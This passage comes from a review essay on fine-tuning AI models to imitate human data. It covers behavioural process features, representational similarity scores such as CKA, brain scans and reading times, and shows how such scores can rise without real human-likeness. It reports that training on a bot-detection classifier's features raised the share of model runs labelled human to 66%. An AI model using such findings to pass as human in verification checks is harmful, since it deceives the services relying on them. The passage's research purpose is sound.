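Rmus and colleagues measured such differences with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen person's run a higher "human" score than a randomly chosen agent's run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the 13 tasks where agents performed about as well as people, process features had a mean AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for output scores.

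The comparison shows that two groups can perform equally well and still be easy to tell apart. It doesn't show that process features would beat output scores on tasks in general, because it uses only the 13 tasks on which performance matched, and that choice almost guarantees a low figure for output scores.

In the digit-span task, where people repeat back a list of numbers, the "process" features include accuracy at the beginning, middle and end of the list. These are more detailed statistics of the same answers, and they contain no direct information about what happens inside the person or the model.

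The team also measured how far a model's runs were from people's on each feature, using Cohen's *d*,

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / pooled standard deviation.

Suppose people repeat a winning choice 60% of the time on average and a model does so 72% of the time, with a standard deviation of 15 points in both groups. Then *d* is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) warns against applying these labels rigidly. If a single feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a *d* of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of 0.71, and a *d* of 0.2 to 0.56. A classifier that combines several features can reach a higher AUC, because small differences add up.

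### Turning the features into a loss

Rmus and colleagues then trained models to behave more like people, to test how well the measure would hold up. They used three tasks that they could present as text: the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the Iowa Gambling Task, and an information sampling task in which players pay to turn over tiles before deciding which of two rows has the higher numbers.

The study compared two training methods on five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The simpler method trains a model to imitate single actions, as Centaur's training did, but on one task at a time. The other starts with a short period of imitation, then adds a second loss that penalises the model when its process features differ from the human averages.

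In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and try to win as much money as they can. *Contextual Factors Affecting Risky Decision Making* describes the standard version. Decks A and B pay about $100 a card, but their penalties leave the player $250 worse off after ten cards. Decks C and D pay about $50 a card and leave the player $250 better off. Players have to learn this from experience.

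The feature loss works as follows:

1. The model reads the game so far and gives each deck a probability, for example 0.15 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.45 for D.
2. The training program uses these probabilities to update the features. If the model last drew from C and won, this turn adds 0.30 to the running totals for "stickiness", the rate of repeating the previous choice, and for "win-stay", the rate of repeating it after a win. It adds 0.75 to the total for good decks, because C and D together have that probability.
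3. The program picks one deck at random according to the probabilities and adds the pick and its outcome to the record that the model reads next.
4. At the end of the game, the program averages each feature over the relevant turns and compares it with the human average. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the gap.

If people's win-stay rate were 0.60 and the model's 0.45, for instance, training would make the model more likely to return to a deck that had just paid out. The program uses probabilities instead of picks because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the pick the same, so the pick doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

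The training loss covers six features of this task. The others are how often the player switches decks after a loss, how evenly the player spreads choices over the decks, and the learning slope, which is how much more often the player chooses good decks in the second half than in the first.

A model could match several of these signs without learning from the payouts. The good decks are always C and D, so a model could produce a human learning slope by shifting towards those letters as the game goes on. It could also match a win-stay rate of 0.60 and a lose-shift rate of 0.40 by repeating its last choice 60% of the time, whatever the outcome. Nobody has shown that the trained models do this, but relabelling the decks would be an easy check.

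The human average may also describe very few people. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* found that 46% of healthy participants had not learned to prefer the good decks after 100 cards. If half of the players chose good decks 80% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, a model that chose them 65% of the time in every game would match the average but resemble neither group.

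Cohen's *d* would be zero for that model, because it compares only averages. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, make the general point that such measures can miss differences in the spread or shape of two distributions. Rmus and colleagues therefore also calculated an energy distance,

2 × (average distance between a model run and a human run) − (average distance between two model runs) − (average distance between two human runs).

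The energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If people's values on one feature followed a standard normal distribution and every model run matched their average exactly, *d* would be 0 but the energy distance would be 0.47.

### What carried over

Each trained model then played the tasks by itself, in open-loop simulation. The researchers trained on about half of the 97 people and compared the model's runs with those of the other half, then swapped the halves. A classifier that had learned to distinguish people from AI models that lacked this training, with an AUC of 0.89, labelled each run as human or not.

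The feature-trained models were tested in three ways. In the first, they played the task they had trained on, and the classifier used the features in their training loss. In the second, they trained on only some of a task's features, and the classifier used the others. In the third, they trained on one task and played a different one. The table gives the share of runs that the classifier labelled human, averaged over the five model sizes.

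| Model | Trained features | Left-out features of the same task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |
| Trained on single actions | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Advantage of feature training | 24 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | No comparable test |

Much of the fall from 66% to 20% across tasks is ordinary failure to transfer rather than a Goodhart effect. The action-trained models also fell, from 42% to 17%, even though their loss never contained any of these features. The features also correlated little between tasks, so a model may have had little to carry over from one task to the next.

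On the left-out features, the action-trained models' score fell by 8 points, perhaps because those features were harder to match, while the feature-trained models' score fell by 27. The 19-point difference is the best estimate of how much of the feature-trained models' high score was specific to the features in the loss.

That estimate is rough, because the advantage of feature training on left-out features ranged from −26 to +27 points across the five models. The true average could easily be zero rather than 5 points. The decline also varied by model. The advantage fell by about 20 to 40 points in three models, barely changed in the 32-billion-parameter model, which had never had one, and grew from 14 to 21 points in the 14-billion-parameter model.

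The results on the distance measures are similar, with even less sign of a benefit on left-out features. The values are averages over the same five models, and lower means closer to people. Energy distances can be compared only within a column.

| Measure and model | Trained features | Left-out features | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's *d*, feature-trained | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Cohen's *d*, action-trained | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
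| Energy distance, feature-trained | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Energy distance, action-trained | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

On the trained features, the energy distance confirms that feature training did more than shift the averages. On left-out features, the feature-trained models' advantage in *d* almost disappears, and they are further from people by energy distance. Two of the five models account for most of that reversal, so it isn't good evidence that feature training does harm. But these figures give little support to the claim that feature training made the models more human-like in ways the loss didn't include.

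Feature training lets the model play from its own earlier choices, so it gets practice in recovering from mistakes, which action training, like Centaur's, doesn't provide. This practice could explain some of the advantage on trained features, but it probably isn't the main cause. If it were, feature training should also have helped with left-out features of the same task, and it helped with those little or not at all.

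Even a left-out feature may not be independent of the trained ones. In the Iowa task, stickiness follows from two other features and the share of turns that come after a win:

stickiness = (share after wins × win-stay) + (share after losses × (1 − lose-shift)).

If 60% of turns follow a win, win-stay is 0.70 and lose-shift is 0.50, then stickiness must be 0.62. A model trained on win-stay and lose-shift could therefore score well on stickiness without learning anything else. A feature left out of the loss is a stricter test when it has no arithmetic link to the features included.

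### Broad training on choices

Centaur's results are the most encouraging for people who train on human data. Although Centaur was not trained on these process features, the classifier labelled 44% of its runs human, compared with 18% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size and at most 8% for the three commercial agents. Its score was almost the same on the left-out features, as expected when neither set was a training target. Its average *d* was 0.44, while the agents' ranged from 1.07 to 1.65.

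Training on choices from many experiments seems to have made Centaur's own behaviour more human-like, as well as improving its predictions. The comparison with Llama isn't perfectly controlled, because the two models may descend from different versions. Centaur was also much closer to people on information sampling (*d* = 0.15) than on the card-sorting test (*d* = 0.76), where Namazova and colleagues had also found it unlike people. The two studies agree fairly well, since Centaur can be closer to people than other models are and still differ from them in ways that matter to a psychologist.

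Narrow training may have helped slightly on unfamiliar tasks. The five starting models averaged 11% before any training on human data, compared with 17% and 20% for the trained models on unfamiliar tasks. But the 70-billion-parameter model gained nothing, and the smallest model gained the most. *Cross-Centaur* instead includes the step from one task to another in the training.

### What the classifier can miss

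A run that the classifier labels human may still be unlike a person's. The classifier was trained to separate people from ordinary AI models, and its training data did not include the fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model could therefore behave in a way typical of neither group and still be labelled human.

The largest feature-trained model may be an example. The classifier labelled 90.5% of its runs human, the highest rate in the study, yet its average *d* of 0.40 was the worst of the five feature-trained models. The smallest model had a *d* of 0.06 and a rate of 74%. The two scores can't both be a good guide to which model is more human-like. A new classifier, trained to tell people from these models, would be a stricter test. Researchers should also report how many new people it labels human, since a classifier with an AUC of 0.89 mislabels some people too, so even a perfect imitation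 would score below 100%.

Roundtable concludes that its test is robust as long as a model's developer doesn't have full access to the features and the classifier. The results support this for the training methods the team tried, but the team trained on three text tasks out of 30, for a few hundred steps at most. The results don't show how a model would do after training on many tasks and features together. All the human data came from one fairly small pool of 97 participants, so "human" here means similar to them. Roundtable also says AI models are not becoming more human-like as they become more capable, but a comparison of a few models at one point in time can't establish a trend.

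The researchers also have a commercial interest, since their product would be more valuable if process features were hard to imitate. Y Combinator's *Proof of Human* describes the product as a service that detects bots and verifies that users are human. Their data partly go against that interest, because direct training raised the share of runs labelled human to 66% with only 30 steps of imitation and up to 150 steps of training on the combined loss.

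## Matching the geometry of internal activations

Representational geometry, the pattern of similarities between items, can be a harder test of human-likeness than answers. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' judgments of sentences were much like people's, but their patterns of similarities between sentences matched people's substantially less. The models also matched people less than people matched each other.

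A geometry score is a formula applied to activations, so training can raise it directly. Even before such training, a network can have human-like geometry but not use it as people do. Afterward, the geometry itself may be human-like only in the ways the formula rewards.

### From activations to a single number

RSA works in three steps.

1. Researchers give the same items to a model and to people. They measure how far apart each pair of items is in the model's activations and, separately, in the human data, which may be brain recordings or similarity ratings.
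2. They write the two sets of distances as two lists in the same order. With 128 concepts, each list has 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 entries.
3. They correlate the lists: RSA score = correlation(model distances, human distances).

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) uses Spearman's correlation, which compares only how pairs of items rank by distance. Suppose people place lion and tiger 1 apart, tiger and banjo 8 apart, and lion and banjo 9 apart. A model with distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 for the same pairs ranks them in the same order, so it scores a perfect 1. The score doesn't reflect that people place the banjo eight times as far from the tiger as they place the lion, while the model places it only 1.25 times as far.

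Linear CKA, the most common version of CKA, compares tables of similarities. Let X be a table with one row per item and one column per model activation, and let Y be the same kind of table for the other system.

1. Subtract each column's average from its entries.
2. For every pair of items, multiply their rows in X entry by entry and add up the products. This gives a table K = XXᵀ, in which a high value means that two items produce similar responses.
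3. Do the same for the other system to get L = YYᵀ.
4. Multiply matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by the overall sizes of the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models with one another, uses an equivalent form that is easier to calculate by hand,

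CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Rotating all the activations together, or multiplying them all by a constant, leaves CKA unchanged.

Procrustes distance takes a different approach. It rotates one system's activations until they lie as nearly as possible on top of the other's, then measures the remaining mismatch. An angular version runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match:

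Procrustes score = 1 − (2/π) × arccos(*s*),

where *s* is the best overlap that any rotation achieves.

### How a score of 0.995 can miss what matters

Suppose a system reads stories about blame, and its activations have two independent components. One has a variance of 10 and tracks where the story takes place. The other has a variance of 1 and tracks whether the character meant harm. A copy of the system keeps the first component and drops the second.

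The number of stories cancels out of the formula, so we can ignore it. For the original, XᵀX has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and its size is √(10² + 1²) = 10.05. For the copy, the size is 10. The squared overlap between them is 10² = 100, so

CKA = 100 / (10.05 × 10) = 0.995.

The copy has lost all information about intent, so no judgement based on it could distinguish an accident from an attack. The table compares it with two other altered copies.

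| Copy | CKA | Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the smaller component | 0.995 | 0.805 |
| Replaces the smaller component with noise of the same variance | 0.990 | 0.726 |
| Drops the larger component | 0.100 | 0.195 |

The last copy keeps everything about intent but gets a CKA of only 0.1. Switching to RSA would not necessarily help, because correlating squared distances also gives 0.995 for the first copy if both components are normally distributed and there are many stories.

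CKA gives little weight to components with small variance because it squares the variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that replacing one component with noise lowers CKA by roughly that component's squared variance divided by the sum of all the squared variances. A component with a tenth of another's variance therefore has only about a hundredth of its effect on the score. Training a model to match the largest components raises CKA a great deal, and training it to match the rest raises CKA very little, regardless of which components the task depends on.

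### Optimising noise to look like a brain

Cloos and colleagues also tested what happens when someone optimises such a score directly, using electrode recordings from five experiments on monkeys. In two, the monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. In the other three, they respectively reached in eight directions, viewed objects from eight categories, and viewed textures or noise.

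For each experiment, they started with a table of random numbers in the same shape as the recordings. They repeatedly adjusted the numbers to raise a similarity score, such as CKA, until it was close to 1. As the score rose, they trained a simple classifier on the synthetic data to see whether it could tell, for example, which feature of the dots the monkey was attending to.

On one of the two dot experiments, the synthetic data reached a CKA near 1 while carrying less information about colour versus motion than the real recordings did. The same happened with a linear regression score that had no safeguard against overfitting. In other cases, some of the optimised data encoded the task better than the recordings did. A high score therefore often accompanied task information but didn't guarantee it.

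The synthetic data are also just a table of numbers that takes no input and performs no task. A real network has to compute its activations from its input, which limits how freely training can arrange them. The experiment therefore shows what kinds of data can score well, but it doesn't show what training a language model on the scores would produce.

Cloos and colleagues looked for the similarity score at which synthetic data encoded most of the task information in the recordings. No single score worked across measures and datasets. In one dot experiment, the necessary score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. A Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough in that experiment, but the other dot experiment required more than 0.8. A CKA of 0.9 with human data therefore means little without a similar analysis of that dataset.

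They also optimised pairs of measures together to see which combinations of scores were possible. On the dataset they present, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. This fits earlier work by Ding and colleagues (2021), who removed components from trained models and found that CKA responded mainly to the loss of the largest components, while Procrustes distance was more reliable.

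Procrustes distance is therefore the safer training target of the two, because it leaves less room for a misleading match. But after training on Procrustes distance, a high CKA score adds little, because a close Procrustes match may already guarantee it. A close Procrustes match after training on CKA would be more informative.

### Changing the score but not the network

A similarity score can also change a lot while a network's behaviour hardly changes. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compare a set of activations with a copy in which some of the items have moved together in one direction. They prove that as those items move further away, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches a fixed value, which is usually low. The value depends on what share of the items stayed in place, how far their centre is from the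 overall average, and how many directions the activations spread over.

Such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer gives that direction no weight. The network then produces the same answers as before, even though CKA indicates that its activations are very different. In principle, moving a single item out of tens of thousands is enough to cause this, although in the experiment the item had to move a long way.

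They then trained an image classifier to change the CKA between its own layers while preserving its answers. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the CKA between all layers and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also trained networks whose charts of layer similarity looked like a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

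The training did not specify how the network should change its score. When Davari and colleagues plotted the activations of the network with raised similarity, they found that those for a group of images from one class had moved far from the rest, much as in the theorem. This is a clear case of ordinary training raising a score through a flaw in the metric. But the experiment measured similarity between layers of an image network, so it doesn't show how easily a language model could reach a high CKA with human data.

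Later work on language models raises similar problems. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used CKA in training to make the models in a group differ from one another, hoping the group would learn more from its data. With image classifiers, this produced more useful activations than starting each model from different random weights. With language models, no version of the method did better than different random starting weights, and Yunis reports that the models learned to satisfy the CKA objective without changing their predictions.

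That experiment pushed CKA down, which is probably easier than pushing it up towards human data. The theorem gives a simple way to make two sets of activations look different, whereas raising the score at least requires matching the largest components. The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to add a similarity term to a language model's loss, because the term can improve without changing what the model does.

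CKA can also be high before any training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which studies how to tell whether one language model derives from another, compared unrelated random activations. With 200 items and 8,192 activations per item, they had a CKA of 0.976. In so many dimensions, random responses to different items are almost unrelated, so both similarity tables have large values where an item meets itself and values near zero elsewhere. The two tables then look alike. For pure normal noise in both systems, the score is about

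*d* / (*d* + *n*),

where *d* is the number of activations and *n* the number of items. A corrected version of CKA gave 0.001 for the same data. RSA largely avoids the problem because it leaves out each item's comparison with itself.

Even a corrected score can depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared the language model OPT-2.7B with brain recordings. When the comparison included information about position in the text, the corrected CKA peaked between about 0.61 and 0.87 in the last layers. Without it, the score for most participants fell to between 0.25 and 0.37 in layers 20 to 25. Some of the similarity may therefore come from word order rather than meaning.

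### What human geometry can add

None of these results shows that human geometry is bad to learn from. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether human geometry helps a machine learn human values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at a post office, and had people rate how moral each action was and how similar the actions were.

A simple learning program then received a table of similarities between the actions, taken from a language model. It tried 25 of the actions and received feedback based on the morality ratings. The program predicts similar ratings for similar actions, so a penalty for one theft also lowers its estimates for other thefts. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

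The more closely a language model's similarity table resembled the human one, the better the program's choices were in both stages. That is only a correlation across models, and the models differed in many other ways. But Wynn and colleagues also changed the tables directly, by gradually blending each one with the human table:

blended table = (1 − *t*) × model's table + *t* × human table,

where *t* is the share taken from the human data. For every model, moving towards the human table significantly improved the program's results on all their measures.

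The blending did not use the morality ratings, so this gain was on something other than the target. The gain was also specific to human values, since the human table was not the best choice when the program had to learn the number of characters in each description.

However, this experiment did not train a language model. The blending only changed the table that the program received, and at *t* = 1 that table contained nothing from the language model. The human table already covered the 25 actions used in the final test, whereas a language model trained on human similarities would have to extend them to actions that nobody had compared. This could be the hard part, because Wynn and colleagues found that errors in the similarities between familiar and new actions did more harm than errors among the familiar ones.

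They also had nine language models choose actions themselves. The correlation between human-like similarities and reward was only 0.10, though most of the models chose so few immoral actions that they had little room to differ. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human similarity data contain useful information about human values, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning a language model on those data would make its values more human.

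*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) proposes that kind of fine-tuning, using judgements about which of two words is closer to a third. It found that even small language models mostly agreed with the majority of people, but that distances between their activations poorly reflected how much people disagreed. Training on the majority's answer alone would not necessarily fix that. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can change the geometry: *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) reports a higher RSA score after training on people's ratings of words.

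### Training on brain activity

The best evidence of gains that carry over comes from studies that train a model so that its activations better predict functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track brain activity through blood flow. These studies don't use RSA or CKA as the training target.

Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained speech models on brain scans from several people at once (*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*). The match to brain activity improved by up to 50%, and the gain carried over to new people and new datasets. For a new person, the trained models needed only a fifth as much scan data as before. They also improved on tasks that depend on meaning, though the brain data had not directly trained them for those tasks.

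These gains have limits. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) describes models that became better at detecting sarcasm after training on the brain activity of people watching the sitcom *Friends*. The improvement held even when the researchers removed every *Friends* clip from the test, but the models didn't get better at recognising sentiment and emotion in a very different set of videos. They did get better at predicting brain activity. Control models trained on the same episodes without the brain data did not, so the episodes alone don't explain that gain.

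Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained three small language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, to remain good at predicting text while their activations became poor predictors of the brain activity of people reading the same stories. They trained control models the same way, but with the brain scans in shuffled order. They then used more than 200 datasets to test how much linguistic information each model's activations contained.

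The models that had lost their match to the brain did worse than the controls, significantly so for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the difference fell just short of significance on one set of stories (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had removed less of the match. Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. A reader's brain activity depends on the text, so training that removes whatever predicts the activity will also remove information about the text. Shuffled scans have no such connection to the text, so training the controls on them removed much less of that information. A stronger control would remove some other signal calculated from the words, to test whether removing the brain signal is especially damaging.

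Their opposite experiment doesn't have this weakness. When they trained models to predict brain activity better, the models did better than the other fine-tuned models in every area of language. They also did better than the original models, particularly on grammar and meaning. Together with the speech results, this suggests that human brain data can teach a model something useful beyond the data themselves. It doesn't show that the model uses what it has learned the way a brain does.

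### Has Goodhart's law spoiled brain comparisons?

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue for internal similarity as a standard for models of the brain. A model passes their test if it differs from a brain by no more than one brain differs from another, in behaviour as well as activity. They expect the objection that Goodhart's law will undermine such a standard, and give several replies.

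Their test lets researchers use several metrics and change them over time. They also point out that brain-similarity scores have levelled off or fallen in several areas, even though researchers were pursuing higher ones. The largest gains came from general advances in AI, such as networks trained to classify photographs. They add that different metrics have usually supported the same broad conclusions about which kinds of model are most brain-like.

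This is a good defence of how researchers have mostly used these scores. Studdiford and colleagues found a related result using human similarity judgements. Language models trained on more text tended to have a more human-like map of concepts (r = 0.33), even though nobody had trained them on the map. If a score rises when models get better at other things, it probably measures more than people's efforts to raise it.

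But the defence doesn't extend to a model trained on the score. Feather and colleagues say that the models they have in mind perform intelligent tasks and are not "trivial direct fits to the data". Past scores may have been hard to inflate largely because researchers were choosing among models built for other purposes. Choosing among a few dozen architectures optimises the score much less than adjusting millions of weights to raise it.

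Using several metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses. CKA and RSA can both be insensitive to a small component, and a high Procrustes score can guarantee a high CKA. Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks with two of the monkey datasets and found that different metrics ranked the networks differently. Their result may differ from that of Feather and colleagues partly because of scale, since metrics can give similar results for large differences between kinds of model but different results for similar networks. A developer choosing among fine-tuned versions of one language model would be comparing similar networks.

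Comparing brains with each other is still useful after training. If a trained model resembles one person's brain much more than other people's brains do, it may have learned that person's quirks or the noise in their scans. Feather and colleagues note another possibility, which is that a model could resemble the average brain more closely than any individual's does. Testing the model on new people would help distinguish these explanations.

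### Brain data that Centaur was not trained on

Centaur avoids the most direct form of the problem because it was trained on people's choices and no brain data. Binz and colleagues tested whether this training also made its activations better at predicting brain activity than those of Llama, its base model. They used linear regression rather than RSA or CKA.

Their first analysis used fMRI scans of 94 people, each making 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression from the model's activations to the region's activity and correlated the predictions with the real activity. Centaur did better than Llama at every layer they compared. The correlation peaked at about 0.37, and a conventional cognitive model did substantially worse than either language model.

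The second analysis used five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. Binz and colleagues predicted activity in the brain's language network, averaged over the five people. Pooled across layers, Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013). The difference was not significant at any single layer.

That is a very small gain. If Llama's correlation were 0.400, an increase of 0.007 would raise the share of variance explained from 16.0% to 16.6%. The lower end of the interval is practically zero. But this analysis was mainly a check that training on psychology experiments had not damaged the model's match to the brain in an unrelated setting, and it supports that more modest claim well.

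The first result is stronger, but its measure was closer to the training data, since Psych-101 includes the two-step task with a different cover story. This fits Orr and colleagues' view that the gain reflects the structure of the task. Most of the advantage disappeared with sentences, where knowing the task doesn't help.

In Da Pelo and colleagues' test, the general language models that wrote out activity levels for brain regions had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93. These are far higher than Centaur's 0.37, but the researchers acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable.

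The correlations for the general models were computed across brain regions, while Binz and colleagues followed each region over successive measurements. Suppose the activity of three regions always stays close to 1, 5 and 9, with small changes from one decision to the next. A program that writes "1, 5, 9" every time will have a nearly perfect correlation across the regions, even though it predicts none of the changes. The same constant prediction would explain nothing in the analysis by Binz and colleagues.

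The general models' estimates of the actual activity levels also had large errors. An obvious baseline is to repeat the example profile from their prompt for every decision. If this baseline also scored about 0.9, the language models would have added almost nothing.

A more direct test of Centaur would apply the same regression method to a second Llama, fine-tuned on the same transcripts but with the human choices replaced by those of simple simulated players. If this model predicted the scans from the two-step task as well as Centaur does, familiarity with the games would be enough to explain the gain. If Centaur predicted them better, training on human choices would have made its activations more brain-like.

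## Training on reading times and word ratings

Training on brain scans improved some models on language tasks that the scans did not cover. Training on reading times and word ratings, two cheaper kinds of human data, had more mixed side effects.

### Surprisal and reading times

Readers slow down at words they didn't expect. A word's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability given the words before it, usually in base 2, so it is the cross-entropy loss in bits. A word with a probability of 0.44 has a surprisal of 1.18 bits, and a word with a probability of 0.01 has 6.64. According to surprisal theory, the time a reader spends on a word increases linearly with its surprisal. The theory concerns the reader's own probabilities, which nobody can observe, so researchers substitute a language model's.

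Psychometric predictive power measures how much a model's surprisals help to predict reading times. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, fitted one regression with only the length and frequency of words and another that added surprisal. Predictive power is the difference per word:

predictive power = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it.

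Higher scores are better, but the values are small. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, scores about 0.0078 on one set of newspaper articles. If the regression's errors are normally distributed, this means surprisal explains roughly 1.5% of the variance left after accounting for length and frequency.

### Tuning a model to predict reading times

Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, turned this measure into a training target. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million weights, on eye-tracking data. They used gaze duration, which is the time a reader spends on a word before first moving to another. Each training step works as follows:

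1. The model reads some text and assigns a surprisal to every word.
2. The training program finds the regression that best predicts the gaze durations from surprisal, length and frequency. An exact formula gives the answer at once.
3. The program calculates the regression's mean squared error.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the best regression on the new surprisals would have a smaller error.

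The full objective, which training tries to raise, is

−(smallest mean squared error) − λ × KL,

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The main experiments set λ to 0, which removes this penalty.

The data came from three collections: newspaper articles (Dundee, 10 readers), short passages (Provo, 84 readers), and Wikipedia sentences and film reviews (ZuCo, 30 readers across two studies). Kiegeland and colleagues trained models on part of each collection and tested them on held-out text from all three. The table shows gains in predictive power averaged over the three model sizes.

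| What the models trained on | Gain on new text from the same collection | Gain on the other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Real reading times | 45% | 16% |
| Real reading times, with a strong KL penalty | 26% | 13% |
| Random reading times | 3% | 2% |

The second column is the stricter test because the other collections differ in both readers and text. The penalty cut the gain on the same collection by more than two-fifths, but cut the gain on the others by only about a fifth. Much of the unpenalised models' gain was therefore probably specific to one collection.

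These figures are somewhat too high. Kiegeland and colleagues scored each model on the test text every 50 steps and reported its highest score, so luck could only raise the result. Training on random reading times gives a rough estimate of this effect, but it may be an underestimate, because random training mostly lowered the score and left few good checkpoints to choose from. The gains of 2% to 6% from ZuCo to Provo could easily be luck, but an average of 16% is less likely to be.

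The percentage gains also start from a small base. Training GPT-2 small on Dundee raised its predictive power there from 0.0078 to 0.0111, so surprisal went from explaining about 1.5% of the leftover variance to about 2.2%.

During training, the regression's coefficient for surprisal tended to grow while the one for word length shrank. Kiegeland and colleagues take this as a sign that surprisal became more predictive, but the models may also have learned to give long words a higher surprisal. The baseline assumes that every extra letter adds the same amount of reading time. If that is wrong, surprisals that partly encode length could improve the fit without being any closer to what readers expect. Using a baseline that allows nonlinear effects of length and frequency, as Wilcox and colleagues did in some of their analyses, would test this.

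### Is a worse language model a more human one?

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 53 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 53 equally likely options. As predictive power rose in Kiegeland and colleagues' experiments, perplexity generally rose too, so the models became worse at predicting text. Their accuracy also fell slightly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, and on LAMBADA, which tests whether it can predict the last word of a story passage. The text they generated often became more repetitive. When GPT-2 medium was trained on Provo, the share of distinct words in its completions fell from 84% to 68%.

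A faithful model of a human reader should predict text less well than the best language models do, so higher perplexity isn't necessarily a Goodhart effect. Wilcox and colleagues had found that models with lower perplexity fitted reading times better, but their models were trained on at most 42 million tokens. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared 17 much larger models from three families and found the reverse, with bigger models in each family fitting worse. The bigger models underestimated the time people spend on names and other nouns, probably because the models had memorised sequences that few readers know. Oh and Schuler (2023) then found, in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, that most models fit best after about two billion tokens of training.

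Some of the worsening in perplexity could therefore come from removing knowledge that readers never had. The other losses are harder to defend this way, because people do well on LAMBADA when they can read the whole passage, and they generally prefer grammatical sentences. A drop on either test therefore makes a model less like them. Predictive power may not reflect such a drop, since Wilcox and colleagues found no significant link between predictive power and knowledge of syntax once they controlled for perplexity.

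A cruder change to a model can also raise the score. In *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023) flattened GPT-2's probabilities without retraining it. They raised each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With *T* = 2.5, probabilities of 0.8 for one option and 0.05 for each of four others become 0.43 and 0.14. A *T* of around 2.5 to 3 raised predictive power on Dundee by 23–43%, depending on the model's size, and by up to 89% on another collection.

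Kiegeland and colleagues' models gained 9–30% on Dundee after training on one of the other collections. Liu and colleagues got gains of similar size by adjusting *T*, a single number that holds no information about particular words or readers. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different regressions and Liu and colleagues chose *T* on the data they tested. Comparing each fine-tuned model with the best flattened version of its original would show how much it had learned beyond being less confident.

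Flattening helped mostly with words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. It tends to raise the surprisal of each token, and a word's surprisal is the sum across its tokens, so long and rare words end up with much higher totals. Liu and colleagues think the improvement may be an artefact of how the model divides words. Flattening also made the probabilities far less accurate as forecasts, raising GPT-2 small's calibration error on Dundee from 1.6% to 28.7%.

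Reading times may capture only part of how people read. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) compared three families of models at many stages of training. The surprisals that tracked reading times best were generally those most like surprisals calculated from counts of single words, pairs and triples. Michaelov and Levy suggest this is because the eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, before the brain has fully worked out how the word fits the context. They don't conclude that people understand text through such counts, and they cite evidence that stronger language models better predict other signs of how people process language.

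Optimising for reading times might therefore make a model more like an early, shallow stage of reading and less like the rest of it. A human-like change can also lower the score. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports one such case. The rise in perplexity is therefore ambiguous, but the losses in grammar and story completion look like real, if small, harm from training on an incomplete metric.

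### A later test on misleading sentences

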